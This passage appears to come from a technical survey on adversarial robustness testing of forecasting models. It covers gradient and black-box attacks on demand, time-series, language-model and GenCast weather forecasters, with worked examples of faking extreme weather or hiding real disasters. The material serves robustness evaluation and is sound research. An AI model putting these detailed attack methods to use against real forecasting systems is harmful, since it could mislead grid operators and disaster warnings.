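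A budget can also limit how many inputs change. *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2022) studies attacks that alter only a few series, and indirect attacks that damage the forecast of one series by altering others. An operator who protected only a town's own demand meter could miss false readings from neighbouring towns that the same model uses. A limit on the number of inputs is a good way to represent an intruder who has gained access to a few devices, but it excludes a software fault that shifts every reading slightly. Without a separate limit on the size of each change, it also allows absurd values in the inputs that do change.

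Arif and colleagues combined several of these limits in an attack on FourCastNet, trying to make its 24-hour forecast resemble the weather expected after 120 hours. When they put no limits on the change, the forecast came closer to this false target than to the real weather at 24 hours, but a meteorologist could easily have spotted the attack in the starting data. They could still change the forecasts considerably when they altered only the near-surface temperature or only a region over South America.

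The attack also penalised unrealistic values and abrupt differences between neighbouring grid points. The smoothness penalty made the change more diffuse; without it, the attack left a visible patch in the target area. The penalty for unrealistic values applies to the resulting weather, not to the size of the change. A temperature of 30 °C is realistic in many places but not in Oslo in January. Because these are penalties rather than strict limits, the optimisation can still produce unrealistic values or abrupt differences if they bring the forecast close enough to the target.

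In time series, the smoothness of a change matters as well as its size. *GENADA* (2026), a paper on attacks against time-series classifiers, describes tests that judge perturbations by their smoothness, variation and norm. One measure is total variation, the sum of the absolute changes from each value to the next. Errors of 0, 1, 2 and 3 in successive readings have a total variation of 3, while errors of 0, 3, 0 and 0 have a total variation of 6. A limit of 4 therefore permits a slow drift that reaches 3 units but forbids a single spike of the same size, even though a loose cable could easily cause one.

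Limits on individual variables can also permit impossible combinations. Suppose the air temperature is 20.0 °C and the dew point, the temperature at which moisture in the air starts to condense, is 19.5 °C. A limit of 1 °C per variable allows the dew point to rise to 20.5 °C. The dew point cannot normally exceed the air temperature, so a simple check would catch this change. Vassilev and colleagues report that attack methods from image research often produce infeasible inputs in fields with similar constraints, such as network security.

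Arif and colleagues describe their perturbations as physically realistic, but their penalties treat each variable separately and do not tie temperature to pressure or wind. Changing temperature alone could make the attack easier to detect.

Requiring changed inputs to stay physically consistent can be too strict. A broken barometer disagrees with the stations around it, so the rule would exclude an ordinary fault. An attacker also has no reason to preserve a physical relationship that the operator never checks. The rule still needs a size limit, because moving a whole storm 200 km east keeps wind, pressure and temperature consistent but is a very large change.

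For most systems, a sensible starting point is to scale the limits to sensor error, apply them only to the inputs an attacker could reach, and add the consistency checks the operator runs. Since nobody knows the right ε exactly, the tester should report the forecast error under attack at several values of ε.

### One reading in several forecasts

None of these limits accounts for the fact that successive forecasts use some of the same readings. Suppose a model computes each forecast by multiplying the last three readings by 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2, newest first, and adding the results. An opponent who wants high forecasts can change each reading by up to 1.

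If the test treats each forecast separately, it can raise the forecast most by adding 1 to the two newest readings and subtracting 1 from the oldest, which gives a rise of 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.1. It can do the same for each later forecast, so it reports a rise of 1.1 every time.

The noon reading enters three successive forecasts, first as the newest value and last as the oldest. The test raised it by 1 for the first two forecasts and lowered it by 1 for the third, but a real record holds only one value for noon. If that value changes by p, the three forecasts change by a total of 0.6p + 0.3p − 0.2p = 0.7p. Since p is at most 1, the average rise over a long run cannot exceed 0.7, and raising every reading by 1 reaches that limit.

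The figure of 1.1 is still correct for an opponent who needs only one high forecast. Starting from unaltered data, the opponent lowers one reading by 1 and raises the next two by 1. The three forecasts then change by −0.6, +0.3 and +1.1, so the opponent has to accept a lower first forecast to raise the third by this much.

The limit of 0.7 also applies only to an opponent who wants every forecast to be high. If errors in either direction are useful, the opponent can raise two readings, lower the next two and repeat the pattern. The forecasts then change by 1.1, −0.5, −1.1 and 0.5 in turn, an average absolute change of 0.8.

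### Temporally unified perturbations

Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, built this restriction into an attack. A temporally unified perturbation changes a variable's value at a given timestamp by the same amount in every input window that contains that timestamp. In their main tests, no value could change by more than 10%.

Their method first calculates how a small change to each reading would affect the forecast error, separately for each window. It then adds these effects for each timestamp across all the windows that contain it, and moves the reading in the direction that increases the total error. In the three-reading example, with higher forecasts as the goal, the effects are 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2, so the total is 0.7 and the reading goes up. The method repeats the calculation ten times, changing each value by up to 1%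 per round and adding the directions from earlier rounds to the new one.

Su and colleagues tested four neural networks on records of electricity transformers, electricity consumption and road traffic. Each model used 96 readings to forecast the next 96. They compared their method with eight earlier attacks, testing each attack on the model used to compute the perturbation and on the other three. The table gives the average increase in mean squared error for their method and for the best earlier attack.

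| Data | Same model, new method | Same model, best earlier attack | Other models, new method | Other models, best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 10.9% | 6.4% | 6.5% | 4.3% |
| Electricity consumption | 25.7% | 8.4% | 8.0% | 4.4% |
| Road traffic | 9.5% | 3.1% | 2.1% | 0.6% |

The effect varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. In forecasts of electricity consumption, the new method increased iTransformer's error by 55.6% but SegRNN's by only 14.8%.

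The comparison puts the earlier attacks at a disadvantage. They compute a separate perturbation for each window, so a timestamp that falls in several windows gets conflicting values, and Su and colleagues had to choose one at random. This breaks up combinations of changes that worked together within a window and probably explains part of the new method's lead.

Su and colleagues also measured how much the restriction reduced the damage, using a network called TimesNet and the traffic data. The strongest earlier attack increased the error by 105% when it could alter each window separately. The new method, limited to one change per timestamp, increased it by 15%. A tester who ignored the overlap would have reported about seven times as much damage. These results cover only one model and one dataset, and a better search might find a more harmful unified perturbation.

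The separate perturbations that badly damaged TimesNet's forecasts had almost no effect on the other three models, whose average error changed by between −1.0% and +0.2%. These perturbations apparently exploited weaknesses specific to TimesNet. The unified perturbations transferred slightly better, raising error by 0.9% on average, but they reduced SegRNN's error by 2.7%.

### When the opponent has to act in real time

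The unified perturbations are consistent, but an attacker altering a live feed could not compute them in time because they depend on future values. To choose the change for one reading, the method uses every window that contains it and the values that later occurred. The last of these values comes 191 readings after the one being changed.

In *INTARG*, Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026) studied an opponent who sees only a recent stretch of data and must decide at each time step whether to attack. The opponent has white-box access to a network that forecasts household electricity use one step ahead. A second model gives a range for each forecast, and the opponent attacks whenever this range is unusually wide compared with recent ones. Attacking fewer than 10% of time steps raised the error by a factor of up to 2.17 on one dataset and 2.42 on another.

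Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues choose time steps with a wide range and describe them as those when the model is most confident. But a wide range normally means that a model is unsure, so their rule seems to select volatile periods instead. Errors are larger in volatile periods even without an attack, so a fair comparison needs the clean error from the same time steps.

The published error also covers only the attacked steps. If the clean error is the same throughout and the opponent attacks 10% of the steps, multiplying the root mean squared error at those steps by 2.42 increases it over the whole record by only about 22%, because √(0.9 + 0.1 × 2.42²) ≈ 1.22. The error at the attacked steps is the more useful figure if the opponent wants to disrupt the evening peak, but the average over the whole month is more useful if they want to bias a month of forecasts.

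## Searching for the most damaging change

After choosing a threat model and a budget ε, a tester looks for the permitted change that does the most damage. With white-box access, the quickest guide is the gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises as each input rises. An attacker keeps the model's parameters fixed and uses these slopes to adjust the inputs so that the loss increases, much as developers use the slopes for the parameters to reduce the loss during training.

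### One step along the gradient

The method behind the panda example, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(f(x), y))

The symbol ∇ₓ stands for the gradient with respect to the inputs, and "sign" replaces each slope with +1, −1 or 0.

In an invented example, a model forecasts summer electricity demand from temperature t and humidity h, both in standard deviations from the seasonal average:

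forecast = 1,000 × t × (1 + 2h) megawatts above average

Humidity matters because people use more air conditioning in humid heat. Today t is −0.05 and h is 0.10, so the forecast is −60, or 60 megawatts below average. An attacker can change each input by up to 0.4 and wants the forecast to be as high as possible, so the loss is the forecast itself.

At today's values, the forecast rises by 1,200 megawatts per unit of temperature and falls by 100 per unit of humidity. FGSM therefore raises t to 0.35 and lowers h to −0.30, which gives a forecast of 140. This is far from the worst case because FGSM measured the slopes before it raised the temperature, and humidity lowers the forecast only while the temperature is below average.

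### Repeating the step

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and measures the gradient again after each one:

δₖ₊₁ = clip(δₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(f(x + δₖ), y)), −ε, ε)

Here α is the step size and k is the step number. The clip is the projection, which cuts any change that exceeds ε back to that limit. With α = 0.1, the attack on the demand model runs as follows.

| Step | Humidity h | Temperature t | Forecast (MW above average) |
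|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −60 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 50 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 180 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 350 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 560 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 630 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 700 |

The first step lowers the humidity, as FGSM did. After that step the temperature is above average, so the slope for humidity has changed sign and the attack starts raising the humidity instead. It ends at 700 megawatts, which is the true maximum for this budget and five times what FGSM reached.

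The projection depends on the budget. Under an L2 limit, it shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε. If the attacker can change only some inputs, the projection also sets the perturbation of the others to zero. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, limit both the size of each change and the share of readings that change. By default they alter only the latest readings, which they found to be the most vulnerable.

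PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget. Su and colleagues describe this as its difference from the older basic iterative method (BIM), which starts from the unaltered input. The random start has an additional use in forecasting. An attacker on live data does not know the outcome y, so many attacks use the model's own clean forecast in its place. At the unaltered input, the forecast equals this reference, so the squared error and its gradient are both zero and an attack that starts there never moves.

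In the demand example, an attack that starts with the temperature slightly raised reaches a forecast of 700 megawatts, 760 above the clean forecast. An attack that starts with the temperature slightly lowered reaches −900, 840 below it. A single run may find only the smaller deviation, so testers restart the attack several times and keep the worst result.

Moving a forecast away from its clean value can also improve it. If demand turns out to be 400 megawatts above average, the clean forecast of −60 is wrong by 460, but the attacked forecast of 700 is wrong by 300. A tester with past data should therefore compare the attacked forecast with the actual outcome, even if the attack did not use that outcome.

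### Steering a forecast to a chosen value

A targeted attack reduces the distance between the forecast and a value the attacker has chosen. The update is the same except that each step goes down the slope of this distance. Suppose the attacker wants the demand model to forecast 300 megawatts. The forecast reaches 180 after two steps and 350 after three, then keeps alternating between the two. Halving the step size after the forecast reaches 350 brings it back to 260 instead, and halving the step size again brings it to 304.

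For a forecast of many hours, the target is a whole curve. Zhang and colleagues build it from the clean forecast:

target at hour τ = a × (clean forecast at hour τ) + c(τ)

Setting a to 1.2 raises the whole curve by 20%, and a negative a flips it. If c grows with each hour, the forecast gradually drifts away from the original, and if c is nonzero only at 18:00, the attack targets only the evening peak. Zhang and colleagues tested six time-series foundation models, which developers pretrain on many series so that they can forecast new ones with little or no further training. Small perturbations, made without knowledge of future values, could reverse trends and shift or rescale the forecasts.

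Other researchers use simpler targets. *Targeted Manipulation* (2025) describes a method that adds a fixed amount to a share-price series in the direction the attacker wants. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025) sets the target to zero in its white-box attacks on the energy forecasts of TimesFM, a foundation model, although an attacker who wanted to mislead a grid operator would choose something more believable than zero demand. PGD did more damage than FGSM in these attacks, as expected.

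### Attacking a probabilistic forecast

Some forecasting models output a probability distribution for the next value. To forecast further ahead, a model such as Amazon's DeepAR draws a random value from this distribution, feeds it back in as if it had been observed, and repeats. Many such sample paths approximate the distribution of future values. An attacker needs the gradient of an average over these paths, even though each path depends on random draws.

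Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*, compared two ways to compute it. In the first, reparametrisation, the attacker draws the random numbers beforehand and keeps them fixed. If the model predicts a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, each sample is

y = μ + σ · η

where η is a draw from a standard normal distribution. With η fixed, y depends on the inputs only through μ and σ, and the attacker can differentiate each path in the usual way and average the results.

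The second method, the score-function estimator, uses how a change in the inputs would alter the probability of each sample. It works even when the attacker cannot differentiate through the samples, but it is much noisier than reparametrisation. For example, if the output y is normally distributed with mean μ = 10 and standard deviation 1, the derivative of the average output with respect to μ is 1. Reparametrisation gives exactly 1 on every draw. The simplest score-function estimate is y(y − μ), which gives 5.25 for a draw of 10.5 and −4.75 for a draw of 9.5. Its standard deviation is about 10, so the attacker needs about 10,000 draws to reduce the standard error to 0.1.

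The attacker also has to choose which property of the distribution to change. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) writes the problem compactly:

minimise ‖E[χ(Y)] − target‖² over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Y is a sample path and E is the average over paths. The function χ (chi) determines which statistic the attacker targets. If χ(Y) = Y, the attacker targets the mean. To change the spread, the attacker can use Y and Y² together, because the variance equals the mean of Y² minus the square of the mean. To attack a quantile, the attacker can sort the samples and follow the gradient of the sample at that quantile.

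Suppose a grid operator's demand forecast has a mean of 1,000 megawatts and a standard deviation of 100, and the operator prepares for the 95th percentile, about 1,164 megawatts. If an attack halves the predicted standard deviation, the operator prepares for only 1,082. The chance that demand exceeds the level it prepared for rises from 5% to about 21%.

Reparametrisation gives a gradient of zero for the probability of crossing a threshold, because each sampled path either crosses or does not, and a tiny input change normally doesn't change whether it does. The tester has to replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth approximation or use the score-function estimator.

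Dang-Nhu and colleagues tested their attacks on forecasts of electricity consumption and of shares in the S&P 500 index. The electricity model read 168 hourly values and forecast the next 24, and the attack tried to halve the forecast for the 18th hour. With a perturbation budget of ε = 1.0, the attack using reparametrisation made the model underestimate consumption by at least 20% in 70% of the test samples. This budget is fairly large, allowing a change of about 7.7% in every reading if ε is measured in the same relative norm as in the stock tests.

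In the stock tests, an attack with ε = 0.016, equivalent to changing 100 prices by 0.16% each, was enough to make a trading strategy lose money. But the attack used future returns to set targets that would reverse the ranking of good and bad shares. A real attacker wouldn't know these returns, so the result is closer to a worst case than to a feasible market manipulation. Reparametrisation also beat the score-function estimator in these tests, changing the model's buy or sell decision in 16% more cases with ε = 0.1.

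The attack's effect may also depend on the particular random draws used to compute it, so testers should measure it on fresh samples. The search is harder still with diffusion weather models such as GenCast, because they generate each state by removing random noise over many rounds.

### Searching without the model's parameters

A black-box attacker can estimate the gradient by asking for forecasts. Raising the temperature in the demand example by 0.01 changes the forecast from −60 to −48, and lowering it by 0.01 gives −72. Dividing the difference of 24 by 0.02 gives a slope of 1,200, the same as before. Zhang and colleagues use a form of this method called zeroth-order optimisation. The attacker then uses the slopes as in PGD.

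This takes two forecasts per input value at every step. A model with 96 input values needs 192 forecasts per step, or 1,920 for a ten-step attack, which is practical against many forecasting services. A global weather model with 69 variables at a million grid points would need 138 million forecasts for one step.

The Simple Black-box Attack, which Zhang and colleagues also use, needs fewer queries because it does not estimate the whole gradient. It picks a direction at random, tries a small step each way and keeps whichever makes the forecast worse. A direction can change a single reading or add a smooth wave across the whole input window. Waves suit models that ignore isolated spikes but respond to broad patterns.

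A transfer attack needs no queries to the target at all, because the attacker computes the perturbation on a substitute model. The method of Su and colleagues includes momentum, which averages each new gradient with earlier ones:

mₖ₊₁ = μ · mₖ + gradient / ‖gradient‖₁

The attack then steps in the direction of the sign of m. Here μ sets how much weight the older gradients keep, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute slopes. Averaging steadies the direction, helps the search leave poor local maxima, and tends to improve transfer. If a transferred perturbation does little damage, the tester cannot conclude that the target is safe, because a substitute more similar to the target might have produced a more damaging one.

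### An attack on language-model forecasters

Some companies offer forecasting models only as a paid service, without access to the parameters. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, designed a query attack for such models, called Directional Gradient Approximation (DGA). It tries to make the forecast resemble random noise:

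1. Ask for a forecast from the clean input.
2. Add a small random signal to the input and ask for a second forecast.
3. Measure how much the signal changed the distance between the forecast and a target series of random noise.
4. Use this change to choose a direction, and move every reading by ε in that direction.

In the published formula, the third step produces a single number, which the attack divides by each entry of the random signal. The final perturbation therefore has either the same signs as the random signal or all the opposite signs. The attacker uses two forecasts only to choose between these two random patterns. This is a weak search, so the errors it finds are probably well below the worst case.

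Liu and colleagues tested eight forecasters. Four used LLMTime, which writes a series as digits and has a general language model continue it. The language models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMA 2 and Mistral. Time-LLM adapts a language model, GPT-2 in this test, to each dataset. TimeGPT is pretrained directly on time series. The last two, iTransformer and TimesNet, are conventional neural networks. Each forecaster took 96 values as input and predicted the next 48. The datasets were two records from electricity transformers and one each of Istanbul traffic, weather and exchange rates. The perturbation was 2% of each dataset's mean.

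The table averages the percentage increases in mean absolute error over the five datasets, calculated from the published errors.

| Forecaster | Random noise | DGA attack |
|---|---|---|
| LLMTime with GPT-3.5 | 5.8% | 26.1% |
| LLMTime with GPT-4 | 11.2% | 30.2% |
| LLMTime with LLaMA 2 | 6.3% | 12.4% |
| LLMTime with Mistral | 7.9% | 12.9% |
| Time-LLM with GPT-2 | 6.7% | 33.0% |
| TimeGPT | 2.9% | 25.2% |
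| iTransformer | 6.4% | 10.4% |
| TimesNet | 1.5% | 4.4% |

On average, the attack did more damage than noise to every model's forecasts, but noise increased the mean absolute error more in three of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, including Mistral on the weather data. The attack's effect also varied greatly between datasets. It increased TimeGPT's error by 65% on the weather data but by only 1.4% on the traffic data.

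Liu and colleagues conclude that language-model forecasters are generally less robust than conventional ones. But the two conventional networks had the full training data for each dataset, while Time-LLM had 10% of it and the others had none. Familiarity with the data could explain part of the difference in robustness. The budget may also make the attack easier on some series. Exchange rates often move by much less than 2% in a day, so a change of 2% of the mean can be large relative to their normal variation.

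### Choosing when to attack

INTARG, the real-time attack by Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues, combines these gradient methods with its rule of attacking when the prediction range is unusually wide. The threshold adapts to recent data, so an attacker who wants to alter 10% of the time steps attacks whenever the current range is among the widest 10% of recent ranges.

The published factors of 2.17 and 2.42 compare INTARG with an attack that ignores the width and alters a similar share of the time steps. The results do not include the error on unaltered inputs, so readers cannot tell from these factors how much the attack damaged the forecasts overall.

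The results at different budgets suggest that much of the advantage comes from choosing moments that are already hard to forecast. On the Pecan Street data, from 25 houses in Texas, FGSM gave these root mean squared errors on a scale where the data's initial range is 1:

| Budget ε | Selected time steps | Non-selective attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.230 | 0.098 |
| 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.130 |
| 0.15 | 0.257 | 0.161 |

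Tripling the budget added only 0.027 to the error at the selected steps but 0.063 to the error of the non-selective attack. If both trends are linear down to a budget of zero, the errors without an attack would be about 0.22 and 0.07. This rough extrapolation suggests that the selected steps already had about three times the error before the attack. The rule may still be useful to an attacker who wants to increase the error in the hours that are already forecast worst.

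### Reporting an attack

A result at one budget can mislead because the ranking of two models may change as ε grows. Zhang and colleagues therefore plot the error under attack against the budget. The budget also needs clear units. Zhang and colleagues scale ε by the variance of each series, which has squared units. If the series is not standardised first, recording the same load in kilowatts instead of megawatts makes the permitted change 1,000 times larger relative to the load.

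The tester should also add random noise of the same size to the inputs and report the resulting error. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, noise raised iTransformer's error by more than half as much as DGA did on average, but raised TimeGPT's by only about a ninth as much. This points mostly to general sensitivity in iTransformer and to a weakness in TimeGPT that an attacker has to look for. Since a single draw of noise may be unusually harmless or harmful, the tester should use many draws and report the average and maximum error.

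Percentage increases in error can make an inaccurate model look robust. TimeGPT's error on the Istanbul traffic data barely rose under attack, but its error without an attack (1.201) was already higher than the error of iTransformer (1.034) or TimesNet (1.047) under attack. An operator choosing between these models also needs the absolute errors.

For a targeted attack, the relevant figure is how much closer the forecast came to the target. Zhang and colleagues use the relative error deviation:

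(distance to target before the attack − distance after it) / distance before it

If the clean forecast is 100 megawatts from the target and the attacked forecast is 25 megawatts away, the value is 0.75. A value of 1 means the attacked forecast reached the target exactly. For an untargeted attack, the value is the increase in error divided by the clean error, which can be very large for an accurate model even if its attacked error is still acceptable.

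Other testers also need to know how thorough the search was, so a report should give the attack method, the number and size of the steps, the number of restarts and, for a black-box attack, the number of queries.

### How a weak search makes a model look safe

If a search stops too early, the attacked error will be low for any model. If the demand attack took ten steps of 0.01 instead of 0.1, no input could move by more than 0.1 in total, and the forecast would reach only about 60 megawatts instead of 700. Something similar may have happened in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (Anand and Pappas, 2026), which tested a forecaster on US births. PGD raised the forecaster's mean absolute error only from 379.1 to 379.5, while an attack that used no gradients raised it to 922.4. The same alarm threshold limited both attacks, but their perturbations could differ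 in size.

Croce and Hein (2020) automated the choice of step size in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Their Auto-PGD starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps increased the loss, or the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far. They combined two versions of this attack with two others, including a black-box one, into a standard test called AutoAttack. They ran it on more than 50 image classifiers that their developers had presented as robust. In all but two cases, accuracy under attack was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10 percentage points.

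Even a long search fails if the gradient doesn't indicate how to change the inputs. Suppose the demand model first rounds its inputs to two decimal places. A tiny change in temperature then has no effect, so all the slopes are zero and PGD does not move. The model looks robust, although raising the temperature by 0.4 would change the forecast greatly.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found this problem in seven of nine defences for image classifiers from a leading conference. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially. Rounding causes what they call shattered gradients. To get around it, the attacker keeps the rounding when computing the forecast but ignores it when computing the gradient. If a defence adds random noise to the inputs, the gradient changes with every run, so the attacker averages it over many runs.

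Gradients can also vanish or explode when a computation feeds its output back into itself many times, as autoregressive forecasters do. If each of 40 forecast steps amplifies a difference by 1.5, the slope is about 11 million, but it is accurate only for tiny changes because the growth soon levels off. It may help to attack a shorter forecast first and start the longer attack from that result. The gradient also vanishes wherever a cut-off applies, as when a solar model replaces negative outputs with zero, so the tester should attack the value before the cut-off.

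Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of a failed gradient search. Adapted to forecasting, they are:

| Sign in the results | Likely fault | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM does more damage than PGD | PGD is stuck, or its steps are too few or too small | More steps, other step sizes, restarts |
| A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one | The gradient is zero or wrong | Replace rounding or cut-offs when computing slopes |
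| Random noise finds a larger error than the attack | The gradient is useless, or the loss is unsuitable | Check for zero slopes and change the loss |
| The attacked error stays level or falls as ε grows | The search misses changes that the larger budget permits | Start from the best perturbation at the smaller budget |
| The forecast stays accurate with an enormous budget | The attack is not reaching the model | Test a large change by hand |

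The fourth sign is the easiest to check. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so the true worst-case error can never fall as ε grows. It can legitimately level off, for example when a solar forecast reaches the farm's maximum output. For such a model, the last sign should be that the error approaches the largest value the output range allows.

Passing all five checks does not prove that a search was good. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the checks miss some cases of hidden gradients, especially in defences that add random noise. Many researchers had begun to treat the checks as a sufficient test.

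The remaining fault is failing to adapt the attack to the defence. If an operator's software removes sudden spikes before forecasting, a perturbation made of spikes will fail, but one computed with the filter included may be smooth enough to pass. Researchers often underestimate how much they must change an attack to suit a defence. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, write that other researchers quickly refute most papers that propose defences. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried to adapt their attacks. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and the team concluded that nobody can fully automate the adaptation. AutoAttack, which is automated, is therefore a minimum test, as Croce and Hein also say.

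The same question arises for new forecasting defences. In *Detect, Repair and Audit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) assume that an attacker knows how their detector for electricity data works, but not its exact settings. They report an F1 score, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, above 0.91 out of 1. But they measured it on inputs from DGA and GenIAS (a generator of realistic anomalies), which other researchers had developed before this detector existed. An attacker with the knowledge they assume could build a similar detector and search for perturbations that damage the forecast without triggering that detector.

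## A worked test on a global weather model

The attack on GenCast by Imgrund and colleagues combines a threat model, a budget and a search in one experiment. Projected gradient descent is hard to use on GenCast, a diffusion model, because calculating the gradient through its many rounds of noise removal takes a lot of computing power.

### How GenCast makes a forecast

GenCast takes two states of the atmosphere, 12 hours apart, and predicts the state 12 hours after the second. Its first estimate of the new state is random noise. A neural network, the denoiser, receives this estimate, the two known states and the current noise level, and returns a slightly less noisy estimate. After 40 of these steps, the noise is gone and the estimate is the forecast. GenCast then uses the forecast as an input for the next 12 hours. Starting again from different noise gives a different plausible forecast,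 and a set of these forms an ensemble.

A two-day forecast takes four 12-hour steps, so the denoiser runs 160 times. To compute the gradient exactly, the attacker would have to work backwards through all 160 runs, keeping or recomputing their intermediate results, and repeat this after every change to the perturbation. GenCast's developers solved a similar problem in training by choosing a noise level at random and training the denoiser to go from that level to a clean state in a single pass.

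Earlier attacks on diffusion models use the same shortcut, but the gradient from a single noise level is unreliable. Suppose the two known states imply a temperature of 20 °C tomorrow, with a standard deviation of 1 °C. The denoiser's best answer is a weighted average of 20 °C and the noisy estimate it receives. The 20 °C implied by the inputs gets 99% of the weight if the noise has a standard deviation of 10 °C, but only 1% if it is 0.1 °C. An attacker who alters the inputs to imply 21 °C therefore moves the answer by 0.99 °C at the high noise level and by 0.01 °C at the low one.

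Using only high noise levels doesn't solve the problem. A single pass from very noisy data returns roughly the average of all possible outcomes, which lacks the detail of a real forecast.

### Two noise levels instead of forty steps

Imgrund and colleagues approximate each 12-hour step with two passes:

1. Draw one noise level at random from the noisier half of the schedule and one from the cleaner half.
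2. Fill the grid with noise at the higher level and denoise it to the lower level.
3. Denoise the result completely.
4. Use this state as an input for the next 12 hours, and repeat until the target time.

A two-day forecast now takes eight passes instead of 160. The attack draws new noise at each of its 50 optimisation steps, so the perturbation has to work for many random draws. The attack also uses momentum, and its step size falls from twice the budget to about a fiftieth of it.

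After each step, a projection brings the perturbation back within the limits. For each variable, it subtracts the average change over the grid and then shrinks the changes if their standard deviation is too large. Suppose the changes at four grid points are 0.3, 0.3, −0.1 and −0.1, and the limit on the standard deviation is 0.1. The average is 0.1, so subtracting it leaves 0.2, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.2. Their standard deviation is 0.2, so the projection halves them.

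To see which parts of the method mattered, Imgrund and colleagues removed each in turn and repeated 200 of their 1,500 attacks. The table shows the resulting change in the forecast as a percentage of the change produced by the full method.

| Version of the attack | Wind speed | Temperature | Precipitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One noise level instead of two | 59.3% | 71.6% | 33.9% |
| No momentum or falling step size | 89.3% | 93.1% | 54.4% |
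| Neither improvement | 56.0% | 62.9% | 18.4% |

A tester who used the simplest version of the method would have found less than a fifth of the damage to precipitation forecasts. The full method is also an approximation, so the worst possible damage to GenCast's forecasts could be greater.

### The test and its budget

Imgrund and colleagues chose 100 places at random from the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres, and a random time in 2022 for each. For each place and time, they tried to raise the forecast wind speed, temperature or precipitation by altering the two input states from two days earlier. The data came from ERA5 on a one-degree grid, with 65,160 points and more than five million values in each state. They measured the effect as the median over five GenCast forecasts.

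To define an extreme, they took the largest departure from the seasonal normal in each year at each grid point and found the 99th percentile of these yearly maxima. They then averaged the percentiles over all grid points, which gave each variable a single threshold for the whole world. A temperature rise that is unremarkable in Siberia might therefore count as extreme, while one that is unprecedented in Singapore could fall below the threshold.

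The budget represents control of one polar-orbiting satellite, which passes over every part of the Earth about twice a day. About 100 satellites supply ECMWF's data assimilation, so Imgrund and colleagues assumed that an average one accounts for roughly 1% of the total observation error. They compared the perturbation with the background error, which is the error of the short forecast used in data assimilation, because the background error is usually smaller than the observation error. They estimated the background error from the difference between GenCast's 12-hour forecasts and ERA5, and limited the added noise to 0.25% of that error's standard deviation.

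If 100 equally weighted satellites supplied all the data, one of them would have to shift its readings by 25% of the background error to move the analysis by 0.25%. A shift of that size would be hard to distinguish from ordinary measurement error.

### False extremes

On average, the attack needed a noise level of about 0.08% to push wind speed or temperature past the extreme threshold, and less than 0.05% for precipitation. At the full 0.25%, it raised the 12-hour average wind by 30.7 metres per second, the temperature by 24.6 °C and the 12-hour precipitation by 221 mm. An average wind of that speed is slightly below hurricane strength.

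Two earlier attacks gave much weaker results. AdvDM, designed for image generators, and DP-Attacker, designed for models that control robots, both use a single noise level. Neither reached the wind or precipitation threshold within the budget, and only DP-Attacker reached the temperature threshold.

Changing the forecast took more noise at places farther from the equator, but the amount stayed within the budget even at the least susceptible places. Imgrund and colleagues suspect that the grid causes this difference, because its points are closer together towards the poles. About half of the points lie beyond 45° latitude, in less than a third of the Earth's area. A more even grid might reduce the difference between places but would not remove the vulnerability.

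### Hidden disasters

In three further tests, the attack was used to try to hide or move a real event. Each test altered the inputs to a forecast made two and a half days before the event's peak. With unaltered inputs, GenCast predicted the event correctly at that lead time.

Cyclone Amphan brought severe flooding to parts of South Asia in May 2020. The attacked forecast had no rain in the target region. In the forecast's intermediate states, the storm released its rain over the ocean and weakened before it reached land, so the sequence would have looked believable to a forecaster who checked it.

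For the European heat wave of 2006, the attack was meant to lower forecast temperatures in only the eastern part of the affected area, but the extreme heat disappeared from the forecast for neighbouring areas too. The attack also produced forecasts of 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea at the height of the heat wave, which are so low that any forecaster would question them. Imgrund and colleagues suggest that an attacker could avoid this problem by aiming for a chosen temperature instead of the lowest possible one.

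In the Hurricane Katrina (2005) test, the attack was designed to reduce the forecast wind near New Orleans and increase it at another point on the coast. The forecast storm moved to the second point. Its centre of low pressure moved too, although the attack optimised only the wind, so the model had evidently shifted the whole storm.

These cases show how flexible the attack is, but three chosen events are not enough to estimate how often it would succeed in hiding a disaster. That estimate would require a larger sample, like the one used in the tests with false extremes.

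### What "less than 0.1% of the measurements" means

Imgrund and colleagues describe the attack as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements. This percentage refers to the amount of added noise, not the share of values changed, and matches the average of 0.08% needed for a false wind or temperature extreme. The perturbation can alter every variable at every grid point in both input states.

The comparison with a single satellite is also about influence. Since about 100 satellites contribute, one supplies far more than 0.1% of the readings. Its readings can affect the analysis almost everywhere, but only slightly at each point, because the other sources outweigh them.

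### Could a statistical test detect it?

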